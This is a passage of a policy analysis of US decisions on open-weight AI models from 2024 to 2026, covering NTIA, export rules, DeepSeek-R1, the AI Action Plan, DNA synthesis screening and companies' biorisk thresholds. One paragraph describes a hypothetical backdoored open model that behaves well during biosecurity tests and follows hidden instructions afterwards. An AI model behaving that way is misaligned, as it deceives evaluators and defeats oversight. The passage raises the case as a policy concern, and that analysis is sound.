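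### The policymaking runway and time bought

At the evaluation stage, NTIA mainly wanted to measure the policymaking runway, the lag between leading closed models and open ones. The definition leaves out the developers' nationality, so the runway can be much longer than the time a ban on American releases would gain.

Stability AI, which publishes open models, gave NTIA figures that illustrate the difference. It estimated that Meta's Llama 2 rivalled OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 after about eight months, and that Falcon-180B, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, exceeded GPT-3.5 after about ten. The runway was thus roughly eight months. If the US government had stopped Meta from publishing Llama 2, and no other comparable model had appeared first, the public would have waited about two more months for Falcon-180B.

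This rough calculation is not NTIA's. Matching GPT-3.5 is easier than exceeding it, and the comparison uses common benchmarks that may have little to do with dangerous abilities. The calculation also assumes that the Falcon team would have finished on the same date without Llama 2. Still, it suggests how much shorter the time bought can be than the runway. The release that would have ended the delay came from Abu Dhabi, so a government that watched only China would have missed it.

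NTIA relied on commenters' estimates of the runway's length, and its own wording was no more specific than "within months or years". It did not estimate how many months a US-only restriction would gain, and none of its monitoring steps required such an estimate. Officials were to compare open models with closed ones, but not American open models with the best foreign open models. They could conclude from the first comparison that they had, for example, eighteen months to write a rule, but might not learn in that time that a Chinese developer was about to make the rule pointless.

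The claim that many US open models were ahead of most foreign closed ones doesn't provide the missing number either. It describes the typical foreign developer, but the time bought depends on the fastest foreign developer willing to publish its weights. If nineteen out of twenty foreign laboratories are two years behind, but the twentieth is level with the US and publishes its weights, a ban on American releases would gain almost no time.

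### Reception and follow-up

The government presented the report as support for openness. NTIA (2024) titled its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". In it, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "embracing openness", while NTIA head Alan Davidson also stressed the call for more active monitoring. FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks* described the findings as "ultimately inconclusive" on whether restrictions were needed. Both descriptions are fair, since the agency favoured openness for the present but had not decided whether restrictions would be needed later.

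In the Open Technology Institute's statement, *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), Prem Trivedi welcomed the report's attention to marginal risk and its recognition that open models can serve US geopolitical interests. He had asked for much of this as a co-author of the institute's comment to NTIA. His summary made the report's conclusion sound a little firmer than it was. He wrote that restrictions "are not currently warranted", whereas NTIA had said that there was not enough evidence to conclude that they were appropriate.

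The recommendations were not binding, and NTIA left most of the work of carrying them out to agencies it did not name. For example, it wrote that "the government" should measure the policymaking runway, but it did not assign the job to an office or set a date.

Before the report came out, Section 4.2(a) of President Biden's executive order already provided for the government to collect some of this information from developers of certain dual-use foundation models, including red-team test results. NTIA cited this as a significant step towards better evidence, and it could have given officials some of the early warning they needed from closed models. But President Trump revoked the order less than six months after NTIA published its report. The AI Safety Institute, which was to do the testing, survived the change of government and became CAISI in 2025.

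## December 2024 to May 2025: Congress, DeepSeek-R1 and an export rule that exempted open weights

Within six months of NTIA's report, a House task force and the Commerce Department both considered open weights again and left them unrestricted. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that it said was about as good as OpenAI's o1. President Trump took office the same day and revoked the order under which NTIA had done its study.

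### The House task force

A bipartisan House task force on AI delivered its report on December 17, 2024, to Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, who had established the task force (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024).

The House task force on AI found only limited evidence that the government should restrict open models, according to The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI*. The task force advised Congress to focus on demonstrable harms from AI while also evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

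The evidence on biological weapons was limited largely because few researchers had looked for a danger. The task force's wording also leans slightly further towards openness than NTIA's. NTIA had judged the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out, whereas the task force said only that the case for restrictions was weak.

Focusing on demonstrable harms makes sense for fraud or faked images, because officials can see what went wrong and change the rules. With a biological weapon, the first evidence of harm might be an attack, and by then the weights would be public. The task force was therefore right to want these threats evaluated separately. But someone has to evaluate models before they are released, and the lawmakers preferred to rely on existing regulators in each sector. The Hill quoted one lawmaker as saying these regulators would need money, technical staff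 and testing standards.

A drug regulator can examine diagnostic software that a company wants to sell to hospitals, but it has much less of a role when an amateur downloads a general model at home. A developer who publishes weights makes them available in every sector at once.

### A control on closed weights

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of certain sensitive goods and technology, issued an export rule called the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Much of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created a control, numbered 4E091, on the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, this would have been the first US export control on model weights.

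BIS justified the rule partly by citing a February 2024 intelligence assessment that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. Its example was a model trained on chemical or biological data that could supply protocols and troubleshooting advice, letting non-experts produce a weapon cheaply. Six months earlier NTIA, which is also part of the Commerce Department, had written that no current model helped with such tasks more than the internet did. The two positions were compatible, because BIS was describing what models could do as they improved. BIS was willing to act on that forecast, at least against closed models.

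The control would initially apply to models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg wrote in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. President Biden's 2023 order had used the same threshold for its general reporting requirement. Companies that needed a licence would face a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

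The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also claimed authority over closed weights produced abroad. Its *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) covered models from foreign data centres that used advanced chips under US control. It also covered foreign models altered by fine-tuning or by quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory.

Companies based in certain partner countries could receive controlled weights without a licence. They could store the weights in most of the world, but not in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. They also had to meet security standards, which BIS would enforce from January 2026. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intruder detection system.

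| What a company wants to do | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Send closed weights above the threshold to a company based in China | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| Send the same weights to a company based in a listed partner country | No licence if storage meets the location and security conditions |
| Send closed weights below the threshold abroad | Outside the new control |
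| Publish weights for anyone to download | Outside the new control, however much computing the training took |
| Offer a closed model to foreign customers through an online service | Outside the new control |

### Why BIS exempted published weights

Export law already defined "published" technology as technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. BIS excluded any model whose weights met that definition. The law firm Akin Gump likewise told its clients, in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), that the control did not cover freely available open weights.

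*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes BIS's reason for the exemption, which was that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". BIS left room to change its position, as NTIA had when it recommended no restriction "at this time".

The exemption limits what the control on closed weights can achieve, because a foreign company that cannot get a closed American model can use the best open one instead. The control therefore denies it only the difference between the two. If BIS refuses a licence for a closed model, and three months later another developer publishes an open model that is equally good at everything the company wanted, the company can download that model. The closed weights may still be worth guarding for commercial reasons, but keeping them from the company no longer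 protects national security.

A sensible threshold would therefore rise with the best open model. BIS could adjust the figure, but computing power is a poor measure of whether an open model has caught up. A developer with better training methods might match a closed model with far less computing power, and BIS would still control the closed model because the open one had not come near the threshold. Officials would notice the problem only by comparing what the models could do, preferably task by task.

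*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the rule "largely symbolic" because of its exemptions. That is too harsh until an open model catches up with the best closed one, because a company denied the closed model's weights would have no equally good substitute.

The exemption also gave developers an odd incentive to publish their weights. A developer needed permission to send closed weights to a single customer in India, for example, but not to release the same weights to everyone. Few companies would give away their most valuable model to avoid asking for permission, but a company has less to lose if it earns its money from advertising, as Meta does, or if its model is no longer the best. In principle, the incentive also applied to Chinese developers who trained on chips under US control.

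The exemption also fits poorly with what BIS wrote about amateurs. Amateurs don't apply for export licences, and a control on closed weights mainly affects companies and governments with the data centres to run them. The control could still protect against amateurs indirectly, by keeping the weights from foreign companies that might leak them or have them stolen. But preventing a leak would make little difference if an open model already gave amateurs the same help.

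BIS also did not restrict online use of closed models. It specifically allowed approved foreign data centres to offer such access, and wrote that it would forbid this only if the government put equivalent limits on computing in the United States. The rule therefore did not stop foreign developers from distilling closed American models, which American politicians would soon accuse DeepSeek of doing.

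### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1 five days after the export rule appeared in the Federal Register. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them.

According to DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as o1 in mathematics, programming and reasoning. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December, so the gap was about four months from the preview, or less than two from the full version. In NTIA's terms, officials who had noticed the new abilities in September would have had a policymaking runway of about four months.

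NTIA had relied on an American lead over most foreign developers, but DeepSeek, which made R1, was an exception. No American developer had published the weights of a similarly strong reasoning model before R1 came out, so a ban on American open releases in 2024 would have bought no time for this kind of model.

That conclusion holds only for the subjects DeepSeek tested, not for help with biological weapons, and a developer's own tests deserve some caution. (CAISI later tested DeepSeek's models independently.)

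NTIA had also feared that Chinese developers would build on American weights, and R1 only partly supports that fear. DeepSeek built R1 on its own model, V3. It also published several smaller models, which it made by training open models from Meta (Llama) and the Chinese company Alibaba (Qwen) on R1's answers. If Meta had kept its weights private, DeepSeek could not have released the Llama versions, but it would still have had R1.

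R1 also showed the weakness of BIS's threshold. Researchers commonly estimate the computing used to train a language model as six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text. DeepSeek reported that V3 had about 37 billion parameters active at a time and that it had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

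This is about a thirtieth of 10^26. It leaves out the further training that turned V3 into R1, but that training would have needed far more compute than V3's to close the gap. If BIS had waited for an open model to reach 10^26 operations before reconsidering its control, R1 would not have led it to do so.

NTIA had hoped that developing countries would choose American open models over those from countries of concern. That was plausible while the American models were better, but after January 2025 a ministry or start-up could get a free Chinese reasoning model that no free American model matched.

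### The end of Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 before anyone in government had time to consider R1 in much depth. The revocation left in place NTIA's recommendation against restricting open weights, but it removed the reporting requirement that part of NTIA's monitoring plan relied on.

Without developers' reports, officials were less likely to get the early warning NTIA wanted from closed models. The US AI Safety Institute could still test models if companies agreed, but a company could now more easily withhold a worrying result from the government.

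Other work under the order was unfinished. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, had just issued a second draft of its guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models, with new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. The comment period ran until March 15, almost two months after the revocation.

On January 23, President Trump signed an order that made American dominance in AI the policy. He told officials to review what agencies had done under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy. Agencies could still have measured the gap between open and closed models, as NTIA had recommended, but NTIA had never assigned that task to an office, and the Biden order was no longer in force.

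Even full reporting under the Biden order would not have covered DeepSeek, because the order applied to companies under American jurisdiction. Officials would have learned about o1 from OpenAI, but they would have learned about R1 at the same time as the public.

### The official reaction to DeepSeek

A week after DeepSeek's release, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, treating the company as a competitor. In February, members of the House treated it as a security risk to its users and introduced a bill to keep its app off government devices.

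*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), was the longest official response and combined these concerns. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, published the report on April 16. They also demanded answers from the chipmaker Nvidia about DeepSeek's use of its chips, according to the committee's announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025).

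The committee's claims about data concern the app. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the committee wrote that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. It also found that the app created security vulnerabilities for its users. These are reasons not to type confidential information into DeepSeek's service, but someone who runs R1 on their own computer need not send DeepSeek anything, and an American company can host the model on American servers. Removing the app from government phones would not affect the published weights.

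Censorship can come from either the app or the weights. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the committee described both automated filtering of the chatbot's answers and built-in biases. Running the model elsewhere removes DeepSeek's filter but leaves whatever bias the company trained into the weights, which users can try to reduce by fine-tuning. The newspaper also reported the committee's finding that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85 percent of responses. That figure is believable for questions about Taiwan or human rights in China, but hardly for all questions.

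None of this shows how good the model is, because a chatbot of any quality can censor its answers and leak its users' data.

The committee's most striking evidence on capability was a remark by an unnamed American AI executive, quoted at the head of its summary, that the US lead was not eighteen months but "closer to three months". HSToday reported this as the committee's own assessment. The executive did not explain in the quotation how to measure the lead, and AI executives may gain from government alarm about China. The difference still matters, because if DeepSeek publishes what it builds, an eighteen-month lead could make a ban on American releases worth considering, while a three-month lead would leave defenders little time to prepare.

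The committee also thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to copy American models and had relied on American chips. If DeepSeek did distil closed American models, BIS's control would not have stopped it, because the rule did not cover online services. The claim about chips better supports export controls, because a developer that needs American hardware may fall behind without it.

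PYMNTS reported in *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* that the committee recommended expanding export controls and enforcing them better. The committee also wanted the government to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise related to advanced AI". SiliconANGLE reported in *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025) that it recommended new restrictions on exporting AI models to China. Chinese companies could still download every American open model unless the restrictions counted publishing weights as exporting them, which would require Congress or BIS to undo the January exemption.

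### The withdrawal of the export rule

The Trump administration was already preparing to abandon the BIS rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced the rule's end. According to Steptoe, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with other countries. Neither objection was that an open model had made the control on closed weights pointless, although R1 had made that argument easier to defend.

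BIS did not repeal the rule that day, but it said it would not enforce it while completing the rescission. It promised a formal notice and a replacement without giving a date, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. The Federal Register record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) links to an entry in the government's regulatory agenda titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

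Nothing changed for open weights, which BIS had exempted from the start. Companies never had to comply with the new control on closed weights, so there is no record of whether it would have delayed anyone.

BIS kept its chip controls and announced steps to strengthen them the same day. Unlike a ban on American open releases, those controls can affect when a Chinese developer finishes its next model, but they cannot stop people from downloading a model that is already public.

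## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, ten weeks after BIS announced the end of its export rule, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies for winning what it called a race for global dominance in AI. The plan endorsed open-weight models more firmly than NTIA had and left decisions about release to developers. It gave no estimate of the marginal risk of open weights, the policymaking runway or how much time a restriction would buy. It recommended guarding against biological weapons by testing models and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

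AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the plan and notes that it applies mainly to government, not to companies. The plan therefore gave developers no new right to publish weights and set no new requirements for doing so.

### The passage on open models

The White House began by saying that open models benefit start-ups, which can adapt them without depending on a closed provider, and the many businesses and governments that have sensitive data they cannot send to such a provider. It added that academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. Most open-weight models come without the training data, so they meet only part of that need.

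These benefits don't depend on where a model comes from. A hospital in Ohio can keep its records private just as well with DeepSeek's R1 as with an American model. If the government blocked an American release, the hospital, like an attacker, would lose only what that model did better than the best foreign one. A close Chinese substitute therefore makes a ban on American weights less useful but also less harmful to users, a point the White House did not discuss.

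The plan's other argument does depend on which country the models come from. The plan said the United States needed "leading open models founded on American values" because open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, which gave them "geostrategic value". Suppose a university in Brazil builds its software and courses around a family of Chinese models. Its graduates will know those models best, and local companies may write tools that work with them, so American companies will find it harder to sell there. On this view, a ban could leave the United States with fewer foreign users long after the delay to its rivals had ended. But it is unclear how attached these users would become, since someone who has downloaded one free model can easily download another.

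The White House wrote that the choice between open and closed release was "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. The government therefore cannot promise that the United States will have the leading open models the White House wants, because American companies may decide to keep their best models closed.

It recommended five actions:

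- develop a market in which start-ups and academics can buy computing power as traders buy commodities, for immediate use or for a later date, without long contracts with the largest cloud companies;
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models, data and software through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme for sharing such resources;
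- build the capacity to run NAIRR permanently;
- publish a new national plan for AI research and development;
- have NTIA bring interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

Only the last of these actions mentions open models. The others would help people whether or not they develop open models, and none would pay a company to train a leading one. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out that NAIRR also needed money and legal authority from Congress. The Center had advised NTIA in 2024. The last action does not favour American models, so a small business that took the advice might well choose a Chinese one. It also directed NTIA to promote the use of open models, whose risks and benefits the agency had weighed a year earlier.

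The White House endorsed openness in the plan without reporting any new measurements. A strategy document need not contain a risk study, and NTIA had already done one. But NTIA had found the evidence insufficient and had asked the government to gather more.

That matters little if a Chinese developer is about to publish an equivalent model, but more if an American developer is far ahead. Suppose CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, finds that an unreleased American model gives amateurs much more help with a pathogen than any public model does, and that the best Chinese developer is a year behind on that task. A ban would buy about a year. Under the plan, CAISI could warn the developer, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. The White House recommended this policy regardless of the size of the lead.

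### Tests of Chinese models and intelligence on foreign projects

The plan's passage on open models immediately follows a recommendation that CAISI study leading Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate. Such tests could help a school or a newspaper choose a model, but they can't show how soon a Chinese developer will match an American one.

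Another recommendation, near the end of the plan, is more useful for estimating how much time restrictions would buy. CAISI and the national security agencies were to look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' AI systems used in the American economy. They were also to compare the abilities of American and rival systems and track how widely people adopted foreign ones. The comparison of American and rival systems is more relevant to that estimate than NTIA's comparison of open and closed models, especially if CAISI makes it separately for dangerous tasks. CAISI has since tested DeepSeek's models.

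A test can miss a backdoor, however. Hopkins described a case in which a hostile state releases a model that answers correctly during biosecurity tests and follows hidden instructions afterwards. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model for as long as they like, but they may not know what would trigger the hidden behaviour.

The White House also wanted intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and White House staff to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects with national security implications. Officials could learn from this about a Chinese model before its release, when CAISI cannot yet download it. They could also combine the intelligence with CAISI's comparisons to help estimate how much time restricting open-weight models would gain, but the White House did not ask anyone to make such an estimate.

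The AI Action Plan did give a rough view of the gap between American and rival models, saying that American models were probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". NTIA had made a similar point when it called closed models a leading indicator of open ones. But a rival can possess a model without publishing it, and an amateur gains nothing from a model that the Chinese government keeps to itself. Officials would need to know both what Chinese developers could build and when they were likely to publish it.

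The passage on open models names no Chinese developer, so reading it as a response to DeepSeek requires an inference. In VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority*, Clément Delangue wrote that the White House had turned a highly technical topic into a key strategy for winning the AI race against China. The policy suited his business, because he runs Hugging Face, which hosts open models. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, describes the tests for Chinese Communist Party talking points as "clearly focused" on increasingly popular Chinese models. Both readings are plausible, since DeepSeek's R1 had come out only six months earlier, but neither shows that DeepSeek prompted the policy on open weights.

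The plan's support for open models is hard to reconcile with its section on international policy. The White House wanted to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", yet a Chinese company can download an American open model as easily as an ally can. NTIA had treated this as a serious drawback of openness. The White House could answer that it would still withhold hardware, since it recommended tracking the location of advanced chips and controlling more of the parts used in chip-making equipment. Like the existing chip controls, these measures would hardly hinder a small military or intelligence project.

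The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* highlighted another recommendation, that American AI infrastructure should be free of foreign adversaries' technology, including software. If officials counted a Chinese model as such software, American data centres might have to stop hosting it. But the recommendation concerns energy, telecommunications and computing infrastructure and does not mention models. It also would not stop anyone from running R1 on their own machine.

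### Testing for biological risk

The White House warned on the plan's final pages that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". Like BIS in January, it described what AI might do. It gave no evidence that the danger had grown since NTIA claimed there was no uplift.

The plan recommended that CAISI test frontier models "in partnership with" their developers for national security risks, mainly weapons and cyberattacks, and that CAISI, the security agencies and research institutions keep the tests up to date. Hopkins, who had called for CAISI to prioritize biological risks, welcomed this. She advised it to concentrate on pandemics, because dozens of expensive tests for lesser dangers would be hard to sustain.

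Hopkins also wanted CAISI to look beyond chatbots. In her account, general language models mainly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, for which vaccines or drugs may exist. Some specialised biological models could also make the worst possible attack worse by helping to design a new pathogen that escapes those defences. Her example was Evo 2, the successor to the Evo model that NTIA had considered too small to meet its definition. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers used 2.25 × 10^24 computing operations to train it, more than twenty times the reporting threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order but far below the order's general threshold. The White House did not replace either threshold. Hopkins suggested that CAISI choose which biological models to test based on their training data and their ability to work with other systems,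 as well as their size.

CAISI works with American developers through voluntary agreements, so a developer can refuse a test or publish its weights after a bad result. Voluntary testing may still work if companies fear being blamed for an attack, and an early warning could help hospitals and vaccine makers prepare. But the White House did not tie any test result to a decision about release. NTIA had at least suggested that officials decide in advance which findings should lead them to consider a restriction.

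### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The plan's other biological safeguard, nucleic acid synthesis screening, applies to materials. Under this screening, a company that makes custom synthetic DNA for laboratories compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. Like the controls on materials in NTIA's example matrix, screening can still work after a developer has published a model's weights.

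The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it wanted this enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government had already issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. President Biden's AI order then led to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. In May 2025 President Trump told agencies to revise or replace that framework by August 1, so the plan repeated a commitment that was due nine days later.

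The government missed the deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, even specialists disagreed about which rules applied. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the old funding requirements as revoked, while Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, expected a stricter stage of the federal standard to begin on October 13, 2026, although the promised guidance had not appeared. Gammack, writing as a DNA supplier in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, said that responsible companies screened orders but could lose business to those that didn't. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening, in an open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

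The White House finally issued its policy on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the terms. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the sequence. NIST will verify the screening systems and try to defeat them in tests. Suppliers must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The rules cover benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, and new machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

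These are real penalties, but they take full effect only in October 2027, more than two years after the White House endorsed open models. During that time, developers could publish the weights of more capable models while the main safeguard on materials was missing or incomplete.

The policy also does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals without federal money, so it is unlikely to reach the feared attacker, an amateur working at home. A supplier may decide to screen all its customers because that is simpler than separating those with federal funding from the rest, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore wanted Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law covering every supplier.

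Other specialists gave the policy qualified praise, according to a *Science* report cited in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover benchtop machines already in use. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, because people can alter DNA without ordering it.

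Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised the problem of split orders, in which a customer buys harmless-looking fragments from several companies and joins them later. The Action Plan had addressed this by recommending that suppliers share data about suspicious customers. Hopkins had suggested that an independent body hold the shared database, so that suppliers could not inspect each other's orders. Under the November policy, screening systems must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. This helps only if at least one fragment looks suspicious. Esvelt still considered split orders a way round the rules.

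AI may also weaken screening. Gammack warned that a model could redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembled anything in the databases but still did the same harm. A biological model with open weights would let someone do this privately. Suppliers therefore need systems that predict what a sequence does and that improve as the models do.

Foreign suppliers could undermine DNA synthesis screening, just as foreign developers could undermine a ban on open weights. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and customers could send orders to whichever country had the weakest rules. ChinaTalk still preferred screening to model safeguards, partly because so many Chinese models are open, and wanted the US and Chinese governments to discuss screening.

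A national rule on DNA has one advantage over a national rule on model weights, because a foreign supplier has to make and ship every order, whereas a foreign developer needs to publish a model only once. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argued that the United States could also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without a treaty by setting conditions on access to American buyers. This seems plausible for large exporters, but such conditions give a company with no American customers no reason to change.

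### Comparison with NTIA and reactions

NTIA and the White House both declined to restrict open weights, but they gave different reasons and left different options for later.

| Question | NTIA report, July 2024 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese releases | Assumed an American lead over most foreign developers and feared that rivals would use American weights | Recommended testing Chinese models and gathering intelligence on foreign projects, but did not discuss Chinese open releases |
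| Biological risk | Claimed that current models offered no uplift beyond the internet; considered later limits on models or materials | Warned of new routes to dangerous pathogens; recommended testing models and screening DNA orders |
| American restraint | Recommended no restriction for now, with monitoring and the option of acting later | Left release to the developer and encouraged open models |

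NTIA and the White House differed most on restricting weights. NTIA made its advice depend on evidence, so worrying evidence could in principle have changed it. The White House treated release as the developer's decision from the start. It did not rule out restricting weights, and the word "fundamentally" leaves some room for exceptions, but it did not explain what would justify one.

FedScoop called the plan a "strong endorsement" of open-source AI. *The White House's plan for open models*, a commentary in the newsletter Interconnects, describes a shift from the Biden order, which mostly covered open models through its rules for large models. It describes NTIA's report as far more positive than the order but less able to set the agenda. That seems right about influence, since a White House plan can direct many agencies at once. The commentary is less fair to the order, which did not restrict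 open release and had commissioned NTIA's study.

Supporters can argue that the White House chose safeguards that would still work if China published more models, whereas a ban on American weights would not. Hopkins praised the screening provision as a key measure against AI-enabled biological threats. Before the November policy, ChinaTalk complained that the administration had promised a stronger framework and then largely lost interest in biosecurity. The policy addresses part of that complaint.

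The White House had proposed sequencing the genomes of life on federal land, partly to provide training data for biological models. Hopkins also questioned whether all of that data should be public, because adversaries could use it to train more capable models, and suggested restricting access to the most sensitive parts. This would affect what models developers could build. If the data exists nowhere else, a foreign developer cannot replace it by publishing another model.

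## What has happened to the biological premise since 2024

NTIA based its biological weapons advice on the claim that no 2024 model gave a weapon-maker more help than the internet did. Nothing published since shows that this was wrong about those models. But in 2025 the developers of the leading closed models began to treat their newest models as though they might give more help than the internet. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, judged that one of its models could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. There is less evidence about open-weight models, and very little of it comes from the US government.

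### How companies classified their closed models

Some leading developers promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a set threshold of dangerous ability. Anthropic's policy requires them when a model reaches a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or when the company cannot yet say that the model is far enough below it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections called ASL-3, which it had not used for any earlier model. It had been able to rule out the need for them in its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them, so it applied them as a precaution. Anthropic later attributed the decision to improving results on its evaluations.

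The protections include classifiers, separate programs that monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related information. They also include more than 100 security controls meant to stop thieves from copying the weights. Neither measure would make an open-weight model much safer.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks with other software, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model meets that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. It made the same decision, in nearly the same words, about GPT-5-thinking, released in August.

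By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, is worded more firmly. In it, Anthropic judged that the model has CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon.

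| Date | Closed model | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stronger safeguards as a precaution; need for them undetermined | No separate finding |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High, without definitive evidence | No separate finding |
| August 2025 | GPT-5-thinking | Treated as High, without definitive evidence | No separate finding |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as reaching the threshold | Below the threshold |
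| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Judged to reach the threshold | Judged to be below it, with some uncertainty |

### What a classification shows

The 2025 classifications show that two companies could no longer confidently rule out a danger, but not that a novice had made, or could have made, anything dangerous with a model's help. The developer of a closed model also gives up fairly little by being cautious, because it can reverse the decision, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. Anthropic, for example, said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

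Anthropic's later comments suggest that its first classification was premature. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, the company said in September 2026 that older models such as Opus 4 had not been capable of meaningfully helping a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It added that its newer models could handle far more complex scientific work. These comments don't quite settle whether the 2025 precaution was necessary, since an amateur can learn a lot from a model that can't help an expert.

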